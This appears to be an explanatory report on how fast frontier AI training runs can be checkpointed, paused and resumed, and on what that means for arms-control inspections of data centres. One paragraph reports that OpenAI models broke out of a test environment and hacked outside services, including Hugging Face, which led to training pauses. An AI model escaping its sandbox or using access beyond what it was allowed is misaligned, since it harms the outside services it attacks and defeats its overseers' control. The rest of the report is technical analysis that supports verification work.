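# How fast a frontier AI training run can be checkpointed, suspended and resumed

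## What a training run is and what it takes to pause one

A training run produces an AI model by repeatedly adjusting the numbers inside the model as it processes data. A run for a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, uses tens of thousands of specialised chips, commonly graphics processing units (GPUs), for weeks or months. Operators routinely save a run, stop it, and later resume it from the same point, mostly because machines break.

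The same routine matters for arms control. Proposed international agreements on AI would restrict large training runs and send inspectors into data centres to check compliance. Under existing arms control treaties, inspectors usually have to announce their visits, often hours ahead. If an operator can stop a run within minutes, it can do so before the inspectors arrive. Inspectors who look only at what the chips are doing will then probably find very little, though they may find a good deal if they can also establish what the chips did last week.

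### One training step

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict what comes next in a text. At the start, the parameters are more or less random and the predictions are useless. Training improves the parameters in small cycles called training steps.

Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on GPU clusters from a company that hosts open AI models, divides a training step into three parts. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of text, typically millions of word fragments, and makes predictions. The backward pass uses the errors in those predictions to compute a gradient for every parameter, which measures how the error would change if that parameter moved a little. Then an update rule called the optimizer shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error,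 and the process repeats with the next batch.

One batch gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient, so Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for each parameter, called the optimizer state: *m*, the average of recent gradients, and *v*, the average of their squares. Adam moves the parameter by an amount roughly proportional to *m*/√*v*, so the parameter moves much further when its gradient has pointed the same way for many steps than when the gradient keeps changing sign. The finished model can be used without these averages, but a training run that loses them cannot carry on as before, because they have to build up again from nothing and the updates in the meantime can be badly sized.

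Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* that a step takes about 20 seconds on average in Meta's work at that scale. During a step the chips hold unfinished results, but at the end of it all of the run's progress is in the parameters, the optimizer state and a marker for the place in the data. The run therefore reaches a clean stopping point about three times a minute.

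### Why one failed chip stops all the others

Large models do not fit on one chip. *How to Parallelize a Transformer for Training*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates that when a model of about 9 billion parameters is trained with Adam, its parameters and optimizer state alone fill the memory of one of Google's chips. Frontier models are far larger, so engineers split them across many chips. They can put different layers on different chips, divide the large tables of numbers inside a layer, or give each chip a share of the parameters and optimizer state and have it fetch the rest when needed. In practice they combine these methods. The chips must then exchange results many times within every training step.

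A replica is a group of chips that together hold one full copy of the model. One replica would take far too long to get through the trillions of word fragments in a modern training set, so operators run several side by side, each on its own share of the data. At the end of each step, the replicas combine their gradients and all apply the same update, which keeps the copies identical. Meta's system, as Salpekar and colleagues describe it, has 10 to 20 replicas of thousands of GPUs each. Each replica sits within one data centre building, where connections are fast, and only the data needed to combine gradients crosses between buildings.

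Most large runs are synchronous, meaning that no replica begins the next step until every replica has finished the current one. If a single GPU fails, its replica is missing a piece of the model and cannot produce a gradient, which the other replicas need to finish the step. The operator cannot continue just by swapping in a spare GPU, because the usual communication software fixes the list of participating chips when it starts. All of the chips have to reconnect, and the whole run goes back to its last saved state. With around 100,000 GPUs, this would happen about every 18 minutes.

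Some training systems can keep running when a chip fails. Salpekar and colleagues built one in which only the replica with the broken GPU drops out while the others continue training, and they measured its recovery on about 98,000 GPUs. Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a more loosely coupled design, in which separate groups of chips train independently and send their changes to a central synchronizer, which proceeds once a minimum number of groups has reported. The evidence for this design is weaker because the tests used roughly a thousand real chips to simulate failures across about a million.

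Both designs complicate an inspection. In an ordinary synchronous run, idle chips in one building mean that the run has stopped everywhere, at least until the operator restarts it without that building. In a loosely coupled run, one building can drop out while training continues in the rest. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises a related worry, that a party could split one large run among several smaller, innocuous-looking data centres. Inspectors who find one site idle would then learn little about whether the whole run has stopped.

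### Saving and restarting

After a failure, a run restarts from a checkpoint, which is a copy of everything it needs to continue, kept in storage that survives the loss of the machines. In Meta's system, the checkpoint contains the parameters, the optimizer state and the position in the data. All replicas hold the same parameters and optimizer state, so only one has to write them out. The position in the data takes up very little space, but without it the restarted run might skip some text or train on the same text twice.

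Developers have put a lot of work into making all this fast, to save money. *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, divides the time lost to failures into three parts: writing checkpoints, redoing the work lost since the latest one, and recovering, which involves replacing hardware and reloading the saved data. Frequent checkpoints reduce the lost work but take more time to write. Larger clusters also fail more often because they contain more parts. A company that trains on 100,000 chips therefore has to be good at restarting, even if it expects no inspections.

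Operators can use the same tools to stop a run deliberately. Epoch AI gives the example of maintenance. A cluster needs regular updates to its drivers and other software, and a synchronous run needs all its machines to match, so the operator saves to durable storage and uses the recovery tools to get through the update. A planned stop is easier than a failure in that the operator chooses when to stop and saves first, so no work is lost. It can also be harder, because the operator may have to reassemble the machines after a long pause, whereas almost all of them are still available after a failure.

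Companies also halt training for reasons unrelated to hardware. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its models had broken out of a test environment in July and hacked several outside services, including Hugging Face's. The company kept its largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, on hold for longer. After another incident it again halted training of its most capable models, then added safeguards and resumed on October 1, as KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports. These halts are good evidence that a leading developer can suspend frontier training and resume it later, but poor evidence of how fast it can do so, because OpenAI had no inspection deadline to meet.

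### The four stages of a pause

A deliberate pause goes through four stages: save, stop, hold and resume.

The operator first saves the run by writing a new checkpoint, or uses the latest existing one and loses the work done since. The operator then stops training by ending the job. During the hold, the run exists only as stored data, and the machines can sit idle, be powered off, or do other work, such as answering users' questions with a finished model. To resume, the operator assembles the machines, starts the software, reconnects the chips, loads the checkpoint, and runs a first training step, which is usually much slower than the ones after it.

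Suspension time is the time from the order to pause until the run is saved and the chips have stopped training. Resume time is the time from the order to restart until training steps are back at normal speed. The hold in between lasts as long as the operator wants and can afford.

The inspectors' lead time is the whole time from the first warning until they have access to the machines. It includes the notice period that the rules guarantee, the journey, and any delay at the gate. Comparing the suspension time with the notice period alone, rather than the whole lead time, underestimates how much time the operator has. An agreement might promise six hours' notice but in practice give the operator a day.

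If the suspension time is shorter than the lead time, the operator can make sure that no chip is training when the inspectors arrive, however long it takes to resume. The resume time does affect how much training time the operator loses, because each pause's loss includes the slow return to normal speed. An operator who can resume quickly could pause for every inspection with little loss. If restarting took a week, pausing every time would be painful, and frequent inspections would be a real constraint even if they never caught anybody.

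### Stopping a run and removing the evidence of it

"They can switch it off before anyone gets there" may mean that the training will have stopped, or that no sign of it will remain. A short suspension time supports only the first claim.

How much the difference matters depends on what the inspection is for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty text, would have inspectors verify that chips are not doing prohibited work such as large-scale training. Where other methods give too little assurance, it requires the owner to power the chips off, with inspectors or another approved mechanism continually verifying that they stay off. A pause is then what the treaty requires, and it lasts as long as the monitoring does. But if inspectors make only a short visit and ask only whether the chips are training that day, the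 operator can pause the run before they arrive, truthfully answer no, and resume after they leave.

Inspectors may instead ask what the site was doing last month. A pause doesn't hide the buildings, chips or cables, but these show only what the site could do, and a site that could train a frontier model could also be used to serve one. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ten such methods, says that for a data centre inspection to reveal an unauthorised run, the chips would probably have to keep activity logs in some form. Without logs, inspectors who arrive during a well-timed pause might see only a large, lawful-looking computer hall. The paper also proposes inspecting the developer through interviews, documents and the transcripts that record a run's progress, all of which remain available after the chips stop.

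Logs help inspectors a good deal, provided that the operator cannot secretly rewrite them. *Summary* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests requiring data centres to log what their chips do and then repeating a fraction of the logged work on hardware that both sides trust. If the repeated work does not match the log, the log is false. This check covers the weeks before the visit, so it matters little whether the chips were busy on the day.

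Other records can be collected without relying on the chips. Synchronous training makes thousands of GPUs alternate between computing and waiting at the same time, which creates a pattern in the facility's power draw. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) finds that a meter on the whole facility's power supply, outside the operator's control, can detect this pattern, and that disguising it is expensive. The meter has to be installed beforehand, because the cluster will already have stopped by the time inspectors arrive with their own.

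Whether an operator can move or alter a piece of evidence depends on who holds it and since when. Meter readings that an outside body collected last week are out of the operator's control, however fast the run stops. The lead time does give the operator a real opportunity to move or alter files and documents on its own premises. But that is separate work that takes its own time, which a figure for how fast the chips stop doesn't measure.

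The checkpoint is the one item the operator must keep to resume the run. Deleting every copy would end the run and lose weeks or months of work. So at least one complete copy of the run's parameters and optimizer state must remain somewhere, though not necessarily in the building that the inspectors visit.

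## How much data a paused run must keep

With the Adam optimizer, a checkpoint takes up about 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes (TB) for a model with a trillion parameters. That is not much data for a large data centre. Developers of several recent large models use an optimizer that reduces this to about 10 bytes per parameter. The number of chips used for training has almost no effect on the checkpoint's size.

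### Where the 14 bytes come from

Most large runs use mixed precision, storing some numbers in 2 bytes and others in 4. Chips calculate faster with 2-byte numbers, so the forward and backward passes use a 2-byte working copy of every parameter. But this copy is too coarse to accumulate small changes. Suppose a parameter equals 1 and the optimizer adds 0.001. In bfloat16, a common 2-byte format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so the sum rounds back to 1, and even a thousand such updates in a row would leave the parameter unchanged.

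The run therefore also keeps a 4-byte master copy of each parameter, which is precise enough to add up small updates, and makes a fresh working copy from it after every step. Adam's two running averages, *m* and *v*, take 4 bytes each:

2 (working copy) + 4 (master copy) + 4 (*m*) + 4 (*v*) = 14 bytes

Real checkpoints come close to this. *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) lists what a widely used training library writes to storage for three Llama 2 language models. The files for the 7-billion-parameter model contain 13 gigabytes (GB) of 2-byte parameters and 82 GB of 4-byte optimizer data, or about 13.6 bytes per parameter. The figures for the other two models are 13.6 and 13.3 bytes per parameter.

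*Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* (Lockwood, 2025) also uses 14 bytes per parameter, in a study of 85,000 checkpoints from 40 large training runs. Lockwood works for a storage company that could see the checkpoints but not the models, and assumed 14 bytes to estimate each model's parameter count. The study is therefore weaker support for the figure than a measurement would be. Lockwood puts the uncertainty in the parameter estimates at about 15%.

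Other published figures range from 12 to 16 bytes per parameter, mostly because people count different things. *Tips and tricks for performing large model checkpointing*, a guide from the cloud provider Nebius, counts 12 because it leaves out the working copy, which the operator can recreate by rounding the master copy. *FFTrainer* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses 16 in a formula for save time. The extra 2 bytes are probably the gradient, which is also held in the chips' memory. The Nebius guide gives 782 GB for a model with 70 billion parameters, although 12 times 70 billion is 840 billion bytes. It evidently uses binary gigabytes, which are 7% larger than decimal ones.

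A checkpoint does not need the gradients. By the end of a step, the optimizer has already used them to update the parameters and running averages, and the next step computes new ones from a new batch. A checkpoint does not need the activations either, which are the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass uses. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (NVIDIA, 2026), DeepSeek-V3, a model with 685 billion parameters, would need 199.5 GB of memory per GPU on 256 GPUs without any memory-saving techniques, and activations would account for 131 GB of that. Operators often discard some activations even within a step and recompute them when the backward pass needs them. (Engineers call this "activation checkpointing", which has nothing to do with saving a run.) An operator who stops between steps loses nothing by leaving out gradients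 and activations, and one who stops in the middle of a step loses at most that step.

### Optimizers that store less

Many of the largest recent models use Muon, an optimizer that keeps one running average instead of Adam's two. Adam uses *v* to scale each parameter's update separately. Muon rebalances the running average of the gradients for a whole table of parameters, so that the update is about equally strong in every direction. It doesn't need *v*, which saves 4 bytes per parameter and leaves 10.

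Developers usually keep Adam for a few parts of the model. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a later family of DeepSeek models, these are the tables that convert word fragments into numbers and back, and some small scaling weights. Adam's state for these parts hardly affects the total. *MUON-RT Reusing the Teacher's Trajectory for Momentum-Free Muon for LLM Self-Distillation* (2026) estimates that it adds only 0.04 bytes per parameter in a model with 10 trillion parameters.

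The largest DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion parameters, so with Muon its checkpoint should be about 16 TB. The 1-trillion-parameter model in the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) also used a version of Muon. So did its successor, the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026 under its AI brand, Kimi (Kimi, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish little about how they train their best models, so 14 bytes per parameter is a sensible figure to plan with. If a run uses Muon, it needs only 10 bytes per parameter, so the plan overstates the checkpoint by 40% but still allows enough time to save it.

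Developers can also store the running averages less precisely. NVIDIA's training software can keep each of Adam's averages in 2 bytes or 1, and convert them to 4 bytes only for the calculation. The checkpoint takes 10 bytes per parameter with 2-byte averages, which NVIDIA reports have a negligible effect on training, and 8 with 1-byte averages. *Effective Quantization of Muon Optimizer States* (2025) extends such compression to Muon, where a 1-byte average would reduce the total to 7 bytes per parameter.

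*M+Adam* (2026) lists a variant of Adam that does without the 4-byte master copy. It keeps 2 bytes for the only copy of each parameter and 2 for each of the two averages, or 6 in all. It uses stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random. In the example above, the parameter would have roughly a one-in-eight chance of moving from 1 to 1.008, so small updates would still add up on average.

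| What the run stores | Bytes per parameter | Checkpoint for 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, 4-byte averages | 14 | 14 TB |
| Adam, 4-byte averages, no working copy | 12 | 12 TB |
| Adam, 2-byte averages | 10 | 10 TB |
| Muon, 4-byte average | 10 | 10 TB |
| Adam, 1-byte averages | 8 | 8 TB |
| Adam, 2-byte averages, single 2-byte parameter copy | 6 | 6 TB |

Developers do all this mainly to free up chip memory. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), for example, explains that the developers chose a method with a single average for a newly added set of parameters because Adam would have needed substantially more memory. Smaller checkpoints are a by-product, and they can shrink only so far this way because the parameters remain. A master copy and a working copy together take 6 bytes per parameter. *Where Should Optimizer State Live?* (2026) describes an optimizer with 1.29 GB of state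 for a model where Adam would need 50.55 GB, but that model was about 400 times smaller than Kimi K3.

### Mixture-of-experts models

The recent DeepSeek and Kimi models are all mixture-of-experts models. Many of their layers contain hundreds of sub-networks, called experts, and a small router picks a few for each word fragment. Kimi K3 uses 16 of its 896 experts at a time. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that this activates 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters.

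The size of a checkpoint depends on a model's total number of parameters, rather than the number of active parameters, which developers often quote. Different word fragments go to different experts, and a batch for the largest DeepSeek-V4 model contains up to 94 million fragments. Practically every expert is therefore used in each batch, and each needs its own optimizer state. At 10 bytes each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 28 TB in a checkpoint, whereas counting only the active parameters would give about 1 TB.

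Training computation depends on the active parameters, so a model can need little computation for its size and still have a huge checkpoint. The largest DeepSeek-V4 model activates 49 billion parameters per token, so it needs roughly an eighth of the computation per token of a model with 405 billion parameters that are all active. Yet its 16 TB checkpoint is nearly three times as large as the other model's would be if it were trained with Adam. A treaty limit on training computation therefore gives little indication of how much data an operator would have to save.

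### What else a checkpoint contains

The remaining items are small and include settings, records of how the files fit together, and the state of the random-number generators. In the 7-billion-parameter model that Maurya and colleagues examined, they came to about 40 megabytes, less than a thousandth of the checkpoint. The run could usually continue without them, but not exactly as it would have if it had never paused.

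One of these items is the run's position in the training data. The data itself is much bigger than the checkpoint. The largest DeepSeek-V4 model trained on 33 trillion word fragments, which would take up 132 TB at 4 bytes each. The operator doesn't have to save the data at a pause, because it is already in storage and training doesn't change it, but the run needs access to it again when it resumes.

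Training software uses random numbers for tasks such as shuffling data and stochastic rounding. A generator produces these numbers in a fixed sequence determined by its internal state, so saving that state lets the sequence continue from the same place after a pause. Without it, the resumed run draws different numbers and gradually diverges from what it would have done uninterrupted. This is usually harmless for the model, but it makes the run harder to check by repeating it.

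The learning rate, a number that multiplies every update, follows a schedule during a run. For Kimi K2, it rose during the first 500 steps, stayed constant for most of the first 10 trillion fragments, and then fell to a tenth of that value over the next 5.5 trillion. A run that resumed near the end of this decline without its step count might restart the schedule, and its updates would soon be ten times too large. DeepSeek also increased the batch size and the length of the training texts as the run went on. The software can calculate all of these values from the settings and the step count, which take up almost no space.

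Some runs have additional state to save. When DeepSeek-V4's training became unstable, the developers temporarily had the router use slightly older parameters than the rest of the model to choose experts. The software computed these choices several steps ahead and stored them. To resume exactly after a pause in this mode, an operator would presumably also have to save either those choices or the older parameters used to compute them.

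### Unfinished outputs in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, such as solutions to programming tasks, and the system then scores them and updates the model's parameters. Some outputs run to hundreds of thousands of word fragments, so many are incomplete at any moment. An operator who pauses the run has to decide what to do with the incomplete outputs.

*DeepSeek-V4* points out that discarding unfinished outputs and starting them again after the pause biases the training. Short outputs are more likely to be complete when the interruption comes, so they survive more often, and the model learns to write shorter answers. DeepSeek instead logs each word fragment as soon as the model produces it. At a pause, the system also saves the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for the text so far, so that the model doesn't have to process that text again.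 The log is small, about 4 megabytes for an output of a million fragments. The cache is larger, but it doesn't have to be kept, because the system can rebuild it from the log, as it does after a serious hardware failure.

When a model is learning to use computers, a paused run may also have to keep the files and running programs from half-finished tasks. DeepSeek trains such models in sandboxes, which are isolated simulated computers, and a single cluster can run hundreds of thousands of them at once. During an interruption, the system keeps the sandboxes and a log of every command and its result. When the run resumes, it reads the earlier results from the log instead of running the commands again, because some commands, such as adding a line to a file, have a different effect the second time. Inspectors could also use these logs to replay any past session, but the operator holds the logs.

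DeepSeek built all this for everyday use. Its scheduler can interrupt any job at any time to free GPUs for more urgent work.

Some training methods also add a full-size item to the checkpoint. In self-distillation, a model learns from a teacher, which can be a running average of its own parameters. The operator has to save this average because it changes during training. In the MUON-RT paper, it takes 4 bytes per parameter, which would raise the total for Adam in ordinary mixed precision from 14 bytes per parameter to 18. Teachers that stay fixed are less of a problem. DeepSeek used more than ten to train a single model, but their parameters were already in storage.

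### Why a bigger cluster does not mean a bigger checkpoint

Adding identical replicas of the model speeds up the run but leaves the checkpoint the same size, because the operator has to save only one of them.

Many systems avoid even keeping duplicates of the optimizer state in memory. NVIDIA gives the memory use per parameter on each chip as 6 + 12/*d* bytes, where *d* is the number of replicas that share the optimizer state. The 6 bytes are the 2-byte working copy and a 4-byte gradient, which every replica needs. The 12 bytes are the master copy and Adam's averages, which the replicas divide among themselves. To save the run, every replica writes its own share, and one of them also writes the working copy.

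Lockwood gives the example of a model with 405 billion parameters on 16,000 GPUs. Its checkpoint is 5.7 TB, less than half a percent of the GPUs' combined memory of 1,280 TB (80 GB each). If all the GPUs shared the writing equally, each would save about 350 MB.

Loosely coupled designs like the one Google DeepMind tested are an exception. Between synchronizations, the groups of chips have slightly different parameters. The operator would have to save each group's state, wait until the groups have synchronized, or accept losing some recent work.

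### Three reference models

Three model sizes, 405 billion, 1 trillion and 2 trillion parameters, cover most of the range for which developers have published details. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 16,000 GPUs. Kimi K2 has 1 trillion parameters, and 2 trillion is between the sizes of the largest DeepSeek-V4 model and Kimi K3.

| Parameters | Full checkpoint with Adam (14 bytes) | Full checkpoint with Muon (10 bytes) | Weights alone (2 bytes) |
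|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion | 5.7 TB | 4.1 TB | 0.8 TB |
| 1 trillion | 14 TB | 10 TB | 2 TB |
| 2 trillion | 28 TB | 20 TB | 4 TB |

The 28 TB figure also matches Kimi K3, which has more parameters but uses Muon. Checkpoint size grows in proportion to parameter count, so a model with 10 trillion parameters trained with Adam would need 140 TB.

Only the weights (the parameters in their 2-byte form) are needed to run the finished model, and they take up a seventh of the space of a full checkpoint with Adam. Developers often compress them further for everyday use. Kimi K3's weights are mostly in a 4-bit format, so they should take up about 1.4 TB, a twentieth of its checkpoint. This difference in size can help inspectors. A site that only runs finished models for users doesn't need master copies or optimizer state, so if inspectors find 14 bytes per parameter there instead of 2, they have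 good reason to ask which training run the data belongs to.

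## Saving the data and stopping the job

An operator can write a full checkpoint of a frontier model to durable storage in roughly half a minute to ten minutes. Training needs to pause for less than a second of that time, because nearly all of the writing can happen in the background. Ending the job afterwards is quick. At the largest sites, the slowest step is probably reducing the power draw, since a power grid cannot safely lose hundreds of megawatts of demand at once, but the chips can stop training long before that step is finished.

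### From chip memory to shared storage

A run's parameters and optimizer state are held in GPU memory, which loses its contents when the power is off. To save them, each GPU copies its share into host memory, the server's ordinary working memory. The server then packs the data into files (serialization) and writes them to its own disks or sends them over the network to shared storage. Files on a server's own disks survive a crash of the job, but the run loses them if that server breaks or is reassigned to another user. Shared storage is a separate system, so the run can restart from it on any machines that can reach it.

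A synchronous save halts training until the files are complete. An asynchronous save halts it only while the GPUs copy their data to host memory, if at all. The servers' CPUs then write the files while training continues.

The halt can be very short because the parameters and optimizer state change only during the optimizer's update, so they can be copied while the forward and backward passes run. Only the update has to wait for the copy to finish, since a copy made during the update would mix old and new values. Each GPU also has little data to copy. In the earlier example with 16,000 GPUs, each GPU's share of about 350 MB could cross a 30 GB/s link to host memory in 12 milliseconds.

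Getting close to that takes a lot of engineering. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a model with 550 billion parameters, describes the work for the model's reinforcement learning stage. Synchronous saves halted training for about 60 seconds each, and writing the files in the background reduced this to 6 to 8 seconds. The developers then overlapped the copying to host memory with transfers between GPUs, and kept the background processes running between saves. They also worked out which GPU writes which part only once, and moved the final check that every machine has finished into the background. These changes cut the stall to under a second.

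Developers save asynchronously because the stalls from synchronous saves add up. In *Cosmos 3* (2026), a report on models for robots and other physical systems, asynchronous saving shortened total training time by 4% for one model and 9% for a larger one, compared with synchronous saves every 30 minutes. Each synchronous save must have halted training for roughly one minute on the first model and three on the larger one. However, Maurya and colleagues point out that some asynchronous systems process the pieces of a checkpoint one after another and can end up slower than a synchronous save.

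A server can also save its data to another server's memory instead of to storage. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ByteRobust that can do this at every training step. It saves each GPU's share of the data in the memory of its own server and of a second server in a different part of the cluster, sending the copies when the network is lightly used. In a test on 16,384 GPUs with a 256-billion-parameter model, training stalled for 0.02 seconds per step, compared with 13 seconds for an ordinary synchronous save. Training kept 99% of its normal speed, compared with 43% when saving synchronously at every step. The GPUs were a weaker type than those in most frontier clusters, but the result fits the arithmetic above.

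In-memory copies protect against faults but are of little help in a deliberate shutdown. Epoch AI calculates that a cluster of 1,000 GPUs would lose its data in one of every 533 training runs with two backup copies, and in one of about 2.3 billion with three. The calculation assumes that machines fail independently. Powering off the whole cluster erases every in-memory copy at once, so the operator has to save a checkpoint to disk first.

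### Save times, calculated and measured

How long the checkpoint takes to reach durable storage depends mainly on two numbers:

save time = checkpoint size ÷ storage bandwidth

Bandwidth here means the rate at which the storage system actually takes in the data. In the survey of 40 large runs, all on storage made by the company VAST, Lockwood found rates of 50 to 200 GB/s, with no clear relation to the size of the model. For the three reference models trained with Adam, this gives:

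| Parameters | Checkpoint | Save time at 50 GB/s | Save time at 200 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion | 5.7 TB | 1.9 minutes | 28 seconds |
| 1 trillion | 14 TB | 4.7 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
| 2 trillion | 28 TB | 9.3 minutes | 2.3 minutes |

Saving a checkpoint would take almost 30% less time with Muon than with Adam. For a model with 10 trillion parameters trained with Adam, it would take between 12 and 47 minutes unless the operator bought faster storage.

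Measured times fall within this range. One run, which Lockwood estimates at 800 billion parameters, wrote a checkpoint to shared storage every 40 minutes. The median write took 3.6 minutes, or about 52 GB/s. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes a production run at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, with 405 billion parameters on 8,960 GPUs. Each save stalled training for an average of 0.59 seconds. It took 51 seconds from the save command until the software had verified that the checkpoint was complete, or about 110 GB/s if the checkpoint contained 14 bytes per parameter. An older ByteDance run with 175 billion parameters on 4,096 GPUs took about 200 seconds per save.

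These saves took much longer than the roughly 2.5 seconds that Epoch AI gives for Meta's Llama 3, which also has 405 billion parameters. Epoch AI calculated that figure by dividing the size of the checkpoint, at 12 bytes per parameter, by the 2 TB/s that Meta's storage can handle. ByteDance's measured save of an equally large model took about 20 times as long, although its storage system is rated at 10 TB/s, which would imply a save of about half a second. Save times estimated from the rated speed of the storage are therefore far too low.

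One reason is that a save is finished only when the slowest machine is finished. Wan, Han and colleagues show this in tests with a 70-billion-parameter model. When they doubled the number of GPUs from 2,400 to 4,800, the time to save the parameters and optimizer state fell from 13 seconds to 9, because more servers shared the writing. But when they also saved the position in the training data and the text waiting in memory for the next batches, the same doubling raised the time from 21 seconds to 25. This extra data is small compared with the rest, but only some of the servers hold it, and they finish last. In another run, on images, uploading the extra data took 73% of the save time until ByteDance's engineers made the files upload in parallel.

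The other reason is that several minutes are good enough for most operators. Once the data is in host memory, a faster write to shared storage does nothing for training speed. Lockwood gives a rule for how much bandwidth to buy:

bandwidth = checkpoint size ÷ (checkpoint interval × overlap)

The overlap is the share of time spent writing a save in the background, and its median was below 10% in almost every run in the survey. For a model with 405 billion parameters, an interval of 15 minutes and an overlap of 10%, the rule gives 63 GB/s. Save times of several minutes therefore reflect the storage that operators choose to buy. An operator with a strong reason to stop quickly could buy storage several times faster, and Lockwood notes that many of VAST's large installations can reach terabytes per second.

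### How often to save, and what an unplanned stop loses

Epoch AI turns the trade-off between stalls and lost work into a formula. Let *t* be the interval between checkpoints, *c* the stall for each save, *g* the number of GPUs and *λ* the rate at which a single GPU fails. Stalls then take up a share *c/t* of the time. Failures arrive at a rate of *gλ*, and each destroys *t*/2 of work on average, because it is equally likely to come at any point between two checkpoints. The total share of time lost is

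*L(t)* = *c/t* + *gλt*/2

The first term falls as the interval grows and the second rises. The sum is smallest where the slope is zero, so −*c/t*² + *gλ*/2 = 0, which gives

*t* = √(2*c*/(*gλ*))

At this interval the two losses are equal and add up to √(2*cgλ*).

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on the Llama 3 run, records 466 interruptions in 54 days. Of these, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected, which is roughly one unexpected interruption every three hours. Confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused about 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Software handled nearly all of them, with significant manual work needed only three times, and the run made progress more than 90% of the time. These figures imply about one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours, so *gλ* is about 0.33 per hour for 16,384 GPUs.

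| Stall per save | Best interval | Time lost to stalls and repeated work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 seconds (ByteDance's measured stall) | 1.9 minutes | 1.0% |
| 2.43 seconds (Epoch AI's calculated save, before rounding) | 3.9 minutes | 2.1% |
| 51 seconds (ByteDance's save, if it were synchronous) | 18 minutes | 9.6% |

These percentages leave out the time to get the run going again after each failure.

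In practice, the intervals between checkpoints vary a lot. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024), which describes an earlier DeepSeek cluster, gives 5 minutes as typical. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a study of a run on 504 GPUs, measured a median of 2.23 hours. An interval that long is workable on a small cluster, because 504 GPUs would have only about one failure every four days if they failed as often as Meta's did.

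Lockwood's 40-minute interval for a much larger run needs a different explanation. Lockwood infers that operators save more often to the servers' own disks, and copy to shared storage only to protect against losing a whole server. Meta found that only about 5% of failures were of that kind. If only one failure in 20 requires the copy in shared storage, the best interval between copies grows by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. Operators also lose little by saving less often than the formula recommends, since doubling the best interval raises the total loss by only a quarter.

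The checkpoint interval determines how much work an operator loses by stopping without a final save. On average, the order to stop comes halfway between two checkpoints, so the run loses half an interval of work. In Lockwood's example, this is 20 minutes. The real loss is slightly larger because a checkpoint is already a few minutes old by the time it is complete. If the save takes 3.6 minutes, the average loss in that example rises to about 24 minutes. In the run on 504 GPUs, half an interval is 67 minutes.

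Losing even an hour of work is trivial in a run that lasts months, and would hardly deter an operator who had to stop at once. Small projects can lose a larger share of their work. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026) describes a job on 16 GPUs that saved only after each full pass through its data and lost about five hours of work when it hung.

### Stopping the job

Deliberate stops are routine. Meta made 47 planned interruptions, nearly one a day, to update machines, settings or data. At ByteDance, Wan, Liu and colleagues counted 9,582 manual restarts in three months across all the company's language model training jobs, mostly to change code or data.

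The operator first decides whether to let the current training step finish. At 20 seconds a step, abandoning it saves little time. Stopping in the middle of the optimizer's update would leave some parameters updated and others not, and the operator would have to go back to an earlier copy.

The next step is the final save. Some older training software ended the job without saving first, so the run went back to its last scheduled checkpoint. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that the developers of a model with 123 billion parameters saved more often than in an earlier run and added a feature that saves the current state before ending a job. The run lost much less work as a result.

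If a scheduled save is already under way when the order arrives, the operator can let it finish and then write a new one, which at worst nearly doubles the save time. Or the operator can use the checkpoint in progress as the final one and lose the few minutes of training since that save began.

The operator then ends the training processes on every server. They should all stop after the same step. Otherwise, in a synchronous run, GPUs that are still working will wait for results from those that have stopped, possibly until a timer runs out. Wan, Liu and colleagues give time limits of 10 to 60 minutes for common training software, but in the 16-GPU job that hung, the wait lasted about three hours. Once the checkpoint is safe, though, the operator can force the waiting processes to end without losing anything.

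The processes that write the checkpoint can keep running after the training job ends. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a separate service on each server that packs and writes the files. If the job crashes after the data has reached host memory, the service still completes the save. The same design would let an operator end the job as soon as the copy to host memory is complete. All chips would then have stopped training about half a minute after the order, although the servers would have to stay on for a few more minutes to write the checkpoint.

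Finally, the operator either releases the machines or keeps them. The cluster's scheduler can give released machines to other jobs. If the operator keeps the machines, their software stays installed and their disks still hold the latest local checkpoint. ByteDance usually keeps them when it stops a run to change the code, partly to save time and partly because new machines may bring new faults. The choice has almost no effect on the suspension time but a large effect on the restart.

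For the three reference models, the suspension time is therefore about one to ten minutes. Finishing the step takes up to 20 seconds, and writing the checkpoint takes nearly all the rest. No published measurements show how long it takes to end the processes on a large cluster, but it should take no more than a minute or so once the data is saved.

### Bringing the power down

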